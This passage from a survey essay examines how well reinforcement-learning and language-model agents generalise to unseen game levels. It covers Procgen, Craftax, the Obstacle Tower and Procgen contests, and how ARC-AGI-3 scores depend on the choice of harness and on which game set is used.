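| CoinRun | 3.3 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 0.0 |
| Dodgeball | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.02 | 0.6 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 2.9 | −0.10 | 1.5 |

CoinRun has the smallest gap, but its agents had learned little more than a blind player could. FruitBot has a larger gap and by far the best agents. In Dodgeball, the agents beat the random player but not the blind one, so they had learned hardly anything that could generalise.

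Heist, in which the player finds coloured keys in a maze to unlock the way to a gem, is a clearer case of memorising. When Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps, they solved 69% of the 200 levels they had trained on but only 30% of new ones. A random player solved 35% of the training levels and 32% of the new ones, so the agents beat random play only on levels they had trained on. These longer runs also used more copies of the game at once than the shorter runs, so training time isn't the only difference between them.

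The way an agent picks its actions can change these results too. In Miner, agents scored 5.9 on new levels when they sampled actions from the network's probabilities, but 0.6 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.2 scored by a random player. Hu and colleagues saw a similar collapse in the GVGAI game GoldDigger, where agents without randomness got stuck against walls. Keshari checked the code behind 11 earlier Procgen projects that tested agents on held-out levels, and found no explicit choice between the two methods in nine of them.

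An agent can also score poorly on new levels because it stopped learning too early, even if it hasn't memorised anything. Agents trained with PPO often stop improving well before they master a task. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these plateaus to unreliable estimates of whether a change to the policy is an improvement. Running far more copies of the game at once makes the estimates more reliable.

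### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the setup with 200 easy training levels. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to all 16 games and tests agents on the full range of easy levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also trains agents on 200 levels but leaves those levels out of the test. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses recorded games from the 200 levels to train a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to each action. Differences in test levels, training time and choice of games make it hard to rank methods across papers.

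Larger networks were among the earliest improvements. Cobbe and colleagues widened their network's layers to two and four times the original size, and scores on new levels rose with each step. The simple Atari network barely learned the games. Keshari, Jesson and Jiang (2024) made further gains by combining a larger network with a change to the learning algorithm.

Better exploration has helped with mazes. Keshari notes that Zisselman and colleagues (2023) raised scores on new levels by having agents take exploratory actions during the test. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) extends the idea to agents that learn by copying recorded play. It describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games to generalise in, where most earlier methods had barely beaten random movement. The researchers recorded 20 games on each of 200 levels. In one set of recordings the players could see everything,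 and in another the researchers hid some information so that the players had to explore.

Some agents copied players who could see the whole maze, and others copied "blindfolded" players who had to search for the goal. Both groups of agents came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the agents that copied the blindfolded players kept improving as they trained, while the others got slightly worse. An agent can copy a direct route to the goal by memorising the maze, whereas searching is a method that also works in other mazes. Both groups trained on the same number of levels, so the type of example can matter as well as the number of levels.

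Planning can also reduce the number of levels an agent needs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the number of training tasks for a planning agent called Skipper and for an agent that doesn't plan. Both generalised better with more tasks, but the non-planning agent performed about as well as Skipper only when it had a new task in every episode.

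*RLVE* (2025) found a related pattern in language models. It trained them using programs that each generate an unlimited number of reasoning problems of one type and check the answers. Training on more types consistently improved results on 50 types that the models hadn't practised. More problems of the same type were no substitute, just as more levels from one generator may not prepare an agent for levels from another.

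### Craftax and worlds without a fixed training set

Much recent work puts no limit on the number of training levels. Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through a series of dungeons, normally generates a new world for every episode. *Craftax* (2024) first tests agents on a smaller version, Craftax-Classic, and reports that PPO with a memory learned to complete almost all of that version's goals within a billion steps. The exceptions were collecting diamonds, which it did fairly often, and eating plants, which it rarely did.

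*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes an agent that earned 71% of the maximum score in the full game, also using PPO with a memory. It started with no knowledge of the game and learned to make armour, cast spells and fight its way down to the sixth dungeon level. In 1,000 episodes, an untrained network never completed 53 of the game's 67 goals.

Cornelisse measures the agent's training in steps, 20 billion in all, rather than by a fixed set of worlds. An episode lasts at most about 100,000 steps, so the agent must have played at least 200,000 episodes. If each episode had its own world, the agent trained on more worlds than the number of mazes that closed the gap in RandomMazes. It can't then have done well by memorising whole worlds, because it would rarely have seen the same one twice.

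But the result doesn't show how many worlds the agent needed. Finding out would take a CoinRun-style experiment in which agents train on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 Craftax worlds. Scores from unlimited training can't replace this experiment. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a setting that makes an agent learn faster from unlimited levels won't necessarily help it generalise from a limited set.

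It is also hard to predict from one game how much training another will need. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits formulas for Craftax and for StarPilot, a Procgen shooting game. They use the available computing power to predict an agent's performance and the best network size and amount of data. The formulas were accurate, but no single simple formula described the whole of training in Craftax. The researchers argue that such laws won't exist for every game.

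For agents built on language models, the number of training levels may not be a meaningful quantity. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four such agents playing in a randomly generated Minecraft world that nobody had scouted. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and killed the game's final boss, the Ender Dragon, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They can't have memorised the map beforehand. But general-purpose models have probably been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, and the team had more than a day to learn its way around a single world.

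## What did contests on generated levels find?

Two contests, in 2019 and 2020, tested agents on new levels generated by a program. In the Obstacle Tower Challenge, the best agent climbed an average of 19.4 floors in towers it had never seen, compared with about 3 for the organisers' own agents, but it had learned partly by imitating people. In the Procgen contest, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, entrants submitted learning algorithms instead of trained agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winning algorithm scored 0.608 on new levels after training on 200 levels per game, and 0.768 with no limit on the number of training levels.

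### The tower and how a program builds it

Obstacle Tower is a three-dimensional game from the game-engine company Unity. The player climbs a tower and has to find the stairs on each floor before time runs out. Floors are numbered from 0. Locked doors, which need a key, first appear on floor 5. From floor 10 the player also has to solve puzzles by pushing a block onto a target.

Unity wanted an alternative to old console games that a player could beat by action replay, according to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge is live*.

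*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes how a program generates each floor of the game's tower from a seed. The program first writes a plan, such as "find the key, solve the puzzle, unlock the door". It then arranges rooms on a grid to fit the plan and fills each room using a hand-made template. The templates leave some details to chance, so a few of them can produce many different rooms. Finally, the program picks the lighting and a visual theme, which determines the textures and the shapes of objects. Many rooms in a new tower will still resemble rooms in old ones.

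### Weak and strong generalisation

Juliani and colleagues use "weak generalisation" for a within-distribution test on new towers, and "strong generalisation" for an out-of-distribution test on new towers with a visual theme the agent has never seen. They used the Ancient and Moorish themes for training and kept the Industrial theme for the strong test.

PPO and Rainbow agents trained for 20 million steps on either one tower or 100. They were then tested on one fixed tower, on new towers, and on new towers with the new theme. This early version of the game had 25 floors. The table gives the average number of floors cleared.

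| Player | Fixed tower | New towers | New towers, new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on 1 tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 1 tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

Rainbow cleared seven floors of the one tower it had trained on, but only one floor of a new tower. Juliani and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the way to the keys and locked doors, because the agents that trained on 100 towers never learned to deal with locked doors. Rainbow did much better on new towers after training on 100. PPO's scores on the fixed tower and on new towers were close after training on 100, but only because it cleared about one floor of each.

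The new theme reduced every agent's average to less than one floor. People also did worse with it but still averaged 9.3 floors. The human scores come from 15 Unity employees who had five minutes to practise. Unity later described them as having no experience of video games, but the paper says only that they had no particular skill at similar games.

Unity left the strong test out of the contest because its own agents had done so badly on it. If most entries had also failed on the first floor, the test would not have helped much to rank them. Unity still considers strong generalisation the better measure of progress, since people manage it easily and agents usually don't.

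Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, whose agent had come seventh in the contest, later trained it again with PPO on 100 towers in three themes (*Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, 2020). To save time, they ended each episode when the agent reached floor 10. The agent averaged about 8.7 floors on its training towers, 6 on new towers in the same themes, and 1 on new towers in the two themes it had never seen. Changing the layout therefore lowered its average by almost 3 floors, and changing the theme as well lowered it by another 5.

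The agent remembered only the last few images, and Pleines and colleagues saw little sign that it planned. It usually wandered through every room it could reach until it picked up the key by chance, and it sometimes tried the same locked door again and again. Wandering works in any tower with a familiar theme, so an agent can pass a test of weak generalisation with crude habits.

### How the winning agents got past floor 10

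The Obstacle Tower Challenge ran from February to July 2019. Entrants could train their agents on 100 towers, and the organisers tested the submitted agents on five hidden towers. Unity kept the game's source code private until the contest ended so that no one could reverse-engineer the test.

An agent had to clear an average of five floors in unseen towers to qualify for the second round. Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge Round 2 begins today* lists 44 qualifying teams out of more than 350. Thirty-three of them averaged between 5.0 and 5.6 floors. Their agents could navigate an unfamiliar tower as far as the first locked doors but seldom got much further.

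Six entries averaged at least ten floors in the final, which used a new version of the game with 100 floors.

| Place | Entry | Average floors | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex Nichol | 19.4 | PPO, human demonstrations, object classifier |
| 2 | Compscience.org | 16.0 | PPO, fewer actions, reshaped rewards |
| 3 | Songbin Choi | 13.2 | PPO with a memory, human demonstrations |
| 4 | Joe Booth | 10.8 | PPO with a memory, human demonstrations |
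| 5 | Doug Meng | 10.0 | IMPALA, another learning algorithm |
| 6 | UEFDL | 10.0 | A2C with a memory, separate networks for floors 0–4 and 5–9 |

Nichol, first author of the Sonic benchmark paper, built his agent in three stages. He first trained a classifier, a network that recognises objects such as doors and boxes, and used it to tell the agent which objects it had seen over the last 50 time steps. He then trained the agent to imitate recordings of people playing. Finally, he used PPO to improve on the imitation. PPO normally includes a bonus for keeping the agent's actions varied, but Nichol replaced it with a penalty for straying too far from what the agent had learned from people, so when the agent tried something new, it tended to be something a person might do.

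This kind of help matters most in the block puzzles on floor 10 and above, because an agent that moves at random rarely pushes a block all the way to its target. Booth (2019), in *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition*, notes that people already know from other games that they can push crates and that triggers open doors. After he added recordings of a person solving the puzzle to the training, his agent learned to solve it some of the time. When he removed them, the agent slowly forgot the solution.

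Pleines and colleagues write that all of the top four entries used human demonstrations, but Unity doesn't mention any in its description of the runner-up, Compscience.org. According to Unity, the team used a penalty similar to Nichol's on the lower floors and dropped it higher up. The team also changed the rewards, gave the agent fewer actions, and for part of the training concentrated on towers where the agent was neither good nor bad. The agent trained for 10 billion steps, 500 times as many as Unity's baselines, so the difference between their scores reflects the amount of training as well as the method.

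The demonstrations can't have helped agents memorise the test towers, because entrants never had access to those towers. Nichol's score of 19.4 floors is therefore good evidence that his agent could handle new towers, but weaker evidence of what an agent can learn through trial and error alone.

Comparisons with people are less certain. Unity says the winning agent performed similarly to experienced human players. But Choi, who became an expert at the game while recording demonstrations, said a human player could reach about floor 30. Unity's employees averaged 15 floors, but they were playing the earlier version of the game.

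### Repeated attempts at the same five towers

The *Obstacle Tower Challenge Official Rules*, published by the contest's host, AIcrowd, state that every entry in a round faces the same five hidden towers. Five towers are a small sample, and teams could submit as often as they liked, with the last submission counting. The Retro Contest, by contrast, used new levels for its final.

Booth's experience shows how much the results varied. Over several submissions, his agent got past floor 10 on each of the five test towers, but never on all five in the same run. During training, it would master some towers and then forget them as it mastered others.

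One bad run could also change an entry's score considerably. Nichol complained on AIcrowd's forum that a bug had ended one of his agent's test episodes at floor 2, and said he had resubmitted the agent. If an agent reaches floor 20 in four towers but only floor 2 in the fifth, its average falls from 20 to 16.4, which is slightly more than the gap between first and second place in the final.

### Submitting a program that learns

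Entrants in the Procgen contest submitted code for training an agent, and the organisers ran it on 20 games. Sixteen were the public Procgen games. According to OpenAI's *Procgen MineRL Competitions*, the organisers created the other four for the contest and kept them secret.

The code trained a separate agent for each game. Under the rules published by AIcrowd, each agent had 8 million time steps and at most two hours on a single graphics card. The organisers then tested the agent on levels from the game's full range and normalised its score. The final result was a weighted average in which the four hidden games together counted as much as the 16 public ones.

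Entrants never received the hidden games, so they couldn't practise on them. They could spend months adjusting their code to the public games, and even write special settings for each one, but those settings wouldn't help with a game they knew nothing about. Each agent did practise on the hidden games, but only on the organisers' computers and for the same number of steps as every other entry.

The hidden games therefore test whether programmers have tuned their code too closely to the public games, while the new levels test whether agents have memorised their training levels.

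The organisers included one of the hidden games in the first round and one in the leaderboard for the second, so entrants could make a change and see whether their overall score went up. Entrants got no such feedback on at least two of the four hidden games before the final.

A related contest used the same safeguard with Minecraft. Its aim was to train an agent to obtain a diamond, using recordings of human players and a limited amount of practice. According to *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2021), the organisers trained each submitted program from scratch for four days on a held-out version of the game with different textures. Obstacle Tower's strong test is similar but gives the agent no practice with the new theme. Because the Minecraft agents trained on the new textures, the test could detect a program written around particular colours but not an agent that had learned to depend on them.

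### Scores with and without a limit on training levels

The final had two tracks. In the generalisation track, agents could train on only 200 levels of each game. The sample-efficiency track measured how much agents learned from a fixed amount of play and did not limit the number of levels. Both tracks allowed 8 million steps of training and tested agents for 1,000 episodes on randomly drawn levels.

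The organisers drew test levels from a pool that included the 200 training levels, as Procgen's standard protocol does. Each game has 2<sup>32</sup> levels, about 4.3 billion, according to a reply in the forum thread *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*. The chance that at least one of 1,000 randomly drawn levels is among the 200 is therefore about 1 in 21,000.

| Entry | 200 training levels | No limit | Difference |
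|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.608 | 0.768 | 0.160 |
| Baseline | 0.200 | 0.370 | 0.170 |

Amazon (2020), which sponsored the contest, reported that more than 500 people in 82 teams took part. It named Dipam Chakraborty and Nhat Quang Tran as winners of the generalisation track, and Adrien Gaidon and Blake Wulfe as winners of the other track. The organisers later reported that Gaidon and Wulfe's team came first in both tracks. It is unclear why the two accounts differ.

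Both teams started from phasic policy gradient (PPG), a learning algorithm related to PPO. Such algorithms train a network to choose actions and to estimate how much reward is still to come. These two kinds of training can interfere if they happen at once, so PPG does them mostly in separate phases but lets them share what the network has learned about the picture. Gaidon and Wulfe added data augmentation, though not in the phase that trains the agent to choose better actions.

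### What the difference between the tracks measures

The difference between a program's two scores measures how much worse it does on new levels when it has few levels to train on. For the winner, training on 200 levels instead of an unlimited number lowered the score by 0.160.

Both scores come from randomly drawn test levels, so the difference between them is not the generalisation gap. To calculate that gap, the organisers would have needed each agent's score on its own 200 training levels. For example, if an agent trained on 200 levels scores 0.75 on those levels and 0.60 on new ones, its generalisation gap is 0.15. If the same program scores 0.70 on new levels after training on an unlimited number, then restricting it to 200 lowered its score on new levels by only 0.10.

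Limiting the number of levels lowered the winner's and the baseline's scores by almost the same amount, so the winner led by about 0.4 in both tracks. This suggests that its main strength was learning more from 8 million steps, whatever the number of levels. However, relative to their scores with unlimited levels, the winner lost 21% and the baseline lost 46%, so by that measure the winner coped better with having few levels.

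A contributor to AIcrowd's forum had raised a similar problem in *Competition metric seems to favor sample efficiency over generalization gap*. If an algorithm can't master even its training levels in 8 million steps, a low score on new levels may mean only that it learns slowly. AIcrowd chose this limit partly because it was difficult. Its PPO baseline made real progress within the limit but was still improving on most games when it reached it.

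Teams could also prepare differently for the two tracks. The team that came second in the 200-level track came seventh in the unlimited track. Another entrant came eighth in the 200-level track and second in the unlimited one. He wrote on AIcrowd that he hadn't optimised his program for the 200-level track, and agreed with Chakraborty that programs tailored to one track did better in it. The rankings may therefore reflect where teams put their effort as much as how well their methods generalise. If a team used different code in each track, the difference between its scores can't be attributed to the number of levels alone.

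### The best of three runs

Some teams scored higher when limited to 200 levels than with no limit. In *How were generalization scores calculated?*, an entrant named Linasklim called this very unlikely, since the 200-level track should be strictly harder. According to the reply, the organisers had evaluated every submission three times in each track and reported the best result. AIcrowd had promised in its rules to average three training runs for the top ten.

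Taking the best of three runs raises every program's score, but it helps erratic programs more than steady ones. If a program's results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose two programs both average 0.50, one with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other with 0.05. Their reported scores would average about 0.51 and 0.54.

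This kind of luck can also explain how a team might score higher in the harder track, especially if its program gained little from extra levels in such a short training time. But it is unlikely to explain the winner's lead of about 0.4 over the baseline.

### Contests after 2020

No contest from 2021 to 2026 appears to have repeated either design in full. The closest are the 2023 Neural MMO competition, which used unseen maps, and the 2025 Planet Wars contest, which used random settings. Neither compared a program trained on a limited set of levels with the same program trained on unlimited levels.

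## What changes when the whole game is new, not only its layout?

An agent that already knows a game only has to find its way around a new map. If the rules and the goal are also new, it has to work out during play what its controls do and what counts as winning. Few contests have tested this. Entrants in the Procgen contest never saw its four hidden games, but their agents trained on those games before the test. Adding new sports to AI-Olympics in every round is still only a proposal.

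The main test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. In March 2026 the best AI model scored about 0.5% on it. In September a newer model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that gives the model observations, memory and tools and passes its actions to the game.

### XLand tells the agent its goal

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train agents in XLand, a three-dimensional environment where a program generates both the worlds and the games. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as being near, on or holding something. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent. A player earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which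 it meets its goal.

After training on about 700,000 games, the agents could play some they had never seen, including Capture the Flag. They earned some reward on every test level that a person could solve. This only required meeting the goal for a single time step, but the levels covered a very wide range of games. When the agents didn't know how to reach a goal, they often experimented until they saw that they had reached it. Another 100 million steps of training on a new task, about half an hour of computing, could greatly raise the score. Agents trained from scratch on such tasks often failed completely.

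An XLand agent's observations include its goal, and the controls and physics stay the same from game to game. A held-out game is therefore a new combination of familiar conditions, and the agent doesn't need to discover any rules to understand it.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The controls are up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

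*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the player isn't told what the objects are, what the keys do to them or what completes a level. The foundation's standard prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. In a game called ls20, for instance, the player has to carry a symbol across a map to a matching object, and change the symbol in several ways before it fits. A person finds this out by moving around and watching what happens.

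Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. Later levels keep the same basic rules but add new objects, layouts or constraints, so the player has to remember what it has learned and keep revising it. *VISTA* (2026) describes this as a central demand of the benchmark. Every game therefore also tests the player on new layouts, but after only a few levels in which to learn the rules.

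The foundation's designers made all the games by hand. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied only on basic ideas such as gravity or the difference between inside and outside. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also aimed for levels that a random player would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although tutorial levels can be easier. A random player solves the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

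The games fall into three sets:

- The **public set** has 25 games, which anyone can play.
- The **semi-private set** has 55 games. The foundation uses it to test commercial models, which run on their makers' computers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak.
- The **fully private set** has another 55 games, which the foundation keeps for its annual contest and shares with very few partners.

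### Scoring by number of actions

The benchmark's measure is called relative human action efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for a completed level as

$$\text{Level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An uncompleted level scores zero. The human figure comes from first-time players. The foundation ranks those who completed the level by their number of actions and uses the median count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even. Only actions in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking before each move doesn't affect its score.

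The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each of which takes a person 10 actions, and an agent completes the first four:

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
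| 5 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 5.5 |

The agent scores 5.5 out of 15, or 36.7%. Even if it had been faster than people on the first four levels, it could have scored at most 10 out of 15, or 66.7%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall result is the average of the scores for all games.

As in the Retro Contest, the score includes the agent's early exploration. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns only 1% for the level, so one that tries everything will do very badly. In its official tests, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a person.

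A score of 100% is well above what most people achieve. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants, who had one attempt at each game. On the public games, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. When the foundation says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two people finished each one.

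### The 2025 preview contest

The foundation tried out the format in the summer of 2025 with three public games and three private ones. Entrants had 30 days, and the organisers tested eight of the 12 submissions on the private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels.

StochasticGoose made limited use of reinforcement learning. As it played, it trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and it tried those actions more often. In one public game it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which objects it could click on. Favouring actions that change the screen speeds up exploration, but the network does not predict whether a change helps. The foundation classed the agent as "Smart Random".

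The contest suited this approach because an agent could take up to 96,000 steps per game, and the ranking depended on levels completed, with the number of actions only as a tiebreaker (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025)). StochasticGoose used 255,964 actions in all. Fluxonian, an entry built on a language model, used only 11,890 and scored 8.04%, above the runner-up's 6.71%, but ranked lower because it completed 5 levels to the runner-up's 13.

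The organisers admitted that some of the games were too easy to solve by random search. They calculated the 12.58% score using preliminary human results and an earlier version of the measure, so it isn't comparable with later scores.

### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The full benchmark came out in March 2026. The table shows how some of the main models scored. "ARC Prize's" means the foundation's minimal harness, and "provider's" means a harness that uses the model maker's memory features.

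| Month (2026) | Model | Set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Provider's | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
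| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider's | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider's | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 81.2% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider's | 97.5% |

A model would average about 0.5% if it completed only the tutorial level, at human speed, in one out of ten games with six levels. Scores stayed that low for months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private set.

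The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which doesn't name the set. They are probably semi-private scores, because the foundation normally tests such models on that set. Opus 5's 30.2% is probably a semi-private score too, because The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as four times the previous record, which fits the semi-private score of 7.8%.

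The 2026 contest used the fully private set, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Tufa Labs' score isn't directly comparable to those in the table because the games were different, the entrants wrote their own harnesses, and their programs had to run offline, which ruled out the large commercial models.

### Known games, harder games or a better harness

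One ARC-AGI-3 score may be higher than another for at least four reasons. The model may be better, its developers may have known the games, its set of games may be easier, or its harness may be better. Only some comparisons can distinguish between these reasons.

| Comparison | Same model | Same games | Same harness | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private and public games | Yes | No | Yes | 7.8% and 13.3% |
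| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's and provider's harness | Yes | Yes | No | 13.3% and 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's and provider's harness | Yes | Yes | No | 62.7% and 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC Prize's and NVIDIA's harness | Yes | Probably not | No | 30% and 100% |

The Decoder's headline comparison is between 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but the two scores come from different games and different harnesses, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

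Developers can study the public games as closely as they like. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a harness that completes every public game perfectly by repeating the moves of human players. This action replay works, as The Brute did on Atari, because the game responds the same way every time. The foundation therefore keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

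Knowledge of the games can also influence a harness less obviously, as programmers keep the features that help on games they know. The foundation hired researchers to write harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The *ARC-AGI-3* report treats this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game is among the three it lists as used to write the harnesses, so the harness seems to have worked very well on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. People also found bp35 much harder. Half of those who tried tr87 finished it, compared with one in seven for bp35.

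ARC Prize has given opposite accounts of which games are harder. Its technical report describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind, which makes them an out-of-distribution test. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize says the public set is harder than the semi-private one and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, which fits the first account, but familiarity with those games could also have produced this result.

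The measure only partly corrects for difficulty. It compares the agent with people on the same level, so an agent isn't penalised just because a level is long. But a level can be easy for people and hard for a model, and the proportion of such levels may differ between the sets. A model that finished training before the games came out couldn't have known any of them, so a gap between its scores on the two sets would have to come from difficulty or chance. The models of early 2026 scored too close to zero on the semi-private games for this comparison to help much.

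The foundation also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap may mean the semi-private games have leaked. This check works only while scores are fairly low, since the gap has to shrink as a model nears 100% on both sets, whether or not anything has leaked.

Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, the developer who placed third in ARC Prize's first interim awards, for entries up to the end of June 2026, said that results on the public games weren't a reliable guide to the leaderboard. This is one entrant's impression, given without figures, and any of the causes above could explain it. Murad's best run had all of his program's optional extras switched off. Tufa Labs, which placed first, likewise found that its model did worse with hand-made tools and better when left to improvise.

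The clearest evidence that a better harness raises scores comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 pictures, while some levels take a person 50 actions.

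OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the same public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Both settings were already part of OpenAI's ordinary products, so they were probably not tuned to these games.

The September results confirm this on games that OpenAI's developers hadn't seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the foundation's harness and 98.4% with the provider's. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. Extra thinking helped a lot with the foundation's harness, where the model lost its reasoning after each move. It made almost no difference with the provider's, where the model could keep its reasoning, perhaps because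 there was little left to gain. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences among scores from 98.4% to 99.9% mean little.

It isn't obvious which harness gives the fairer result. A person playing one of these games remembers what they have just worked out, and in a game with unknown rules, those discoveries are most of what there is to learn. But a common harness puts every company's model under the same conditions. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general features available to all of a company's customers, but not harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The foundation now reports the two kinds of result separately.

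Several groups have scored much higher on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.35%, compared with 13.3% for the same model in the foundation's harness. Part of this increase arose because the team reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better score.

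NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and a harness called AVO, compared with a "30% model baseline". If that baseline is the official semi-private score, the 70-point increase combines the effects of the harness and the different games. NVIDIA first built AVO for programming tasks and changed only the tools that connect it to the game, so the harness probably isn't closely fitted to ARC-AGI-3. Running Schema and AVO on the semi-private set would show how much of their success depends on the public games.

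### What "unseen" means for a language model

Most of the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from language models. Companies train these models partly with reinforcement learning, but the models did not practise on the test games the way a CoinRun agent practises on its levels. The same is true of June's prizewinning entries. Tufa Labs used a version of Qwen that plays by writing and running short programs, and the other two winners showed pictures of the board to a version of Gemma. By contrast, StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel, the top two entries in the 2025 preview, both trained networks on the test games while playing them.

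A language model's weights stay fixed during the test, so the test is zero-shot by the usual definition. The model learns about a game only by rereading its own notes and reasoning. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It can't have done this by recalling the games' solutions unless the semi-private games had leaked.

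But "unseen" means something weaker here than it does in CoinRun. An agent that starts from random weights has seen only its training levels, and researchers can list them all. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, which probably includes descriptions of many puzzle games, and outsiders can't check what it contains. A new ARC-AGI-3 game may therefore be a kind of puzzle the model already knows. It may also be familiar to the people who set the human baseline, many of whom must have played video games before.

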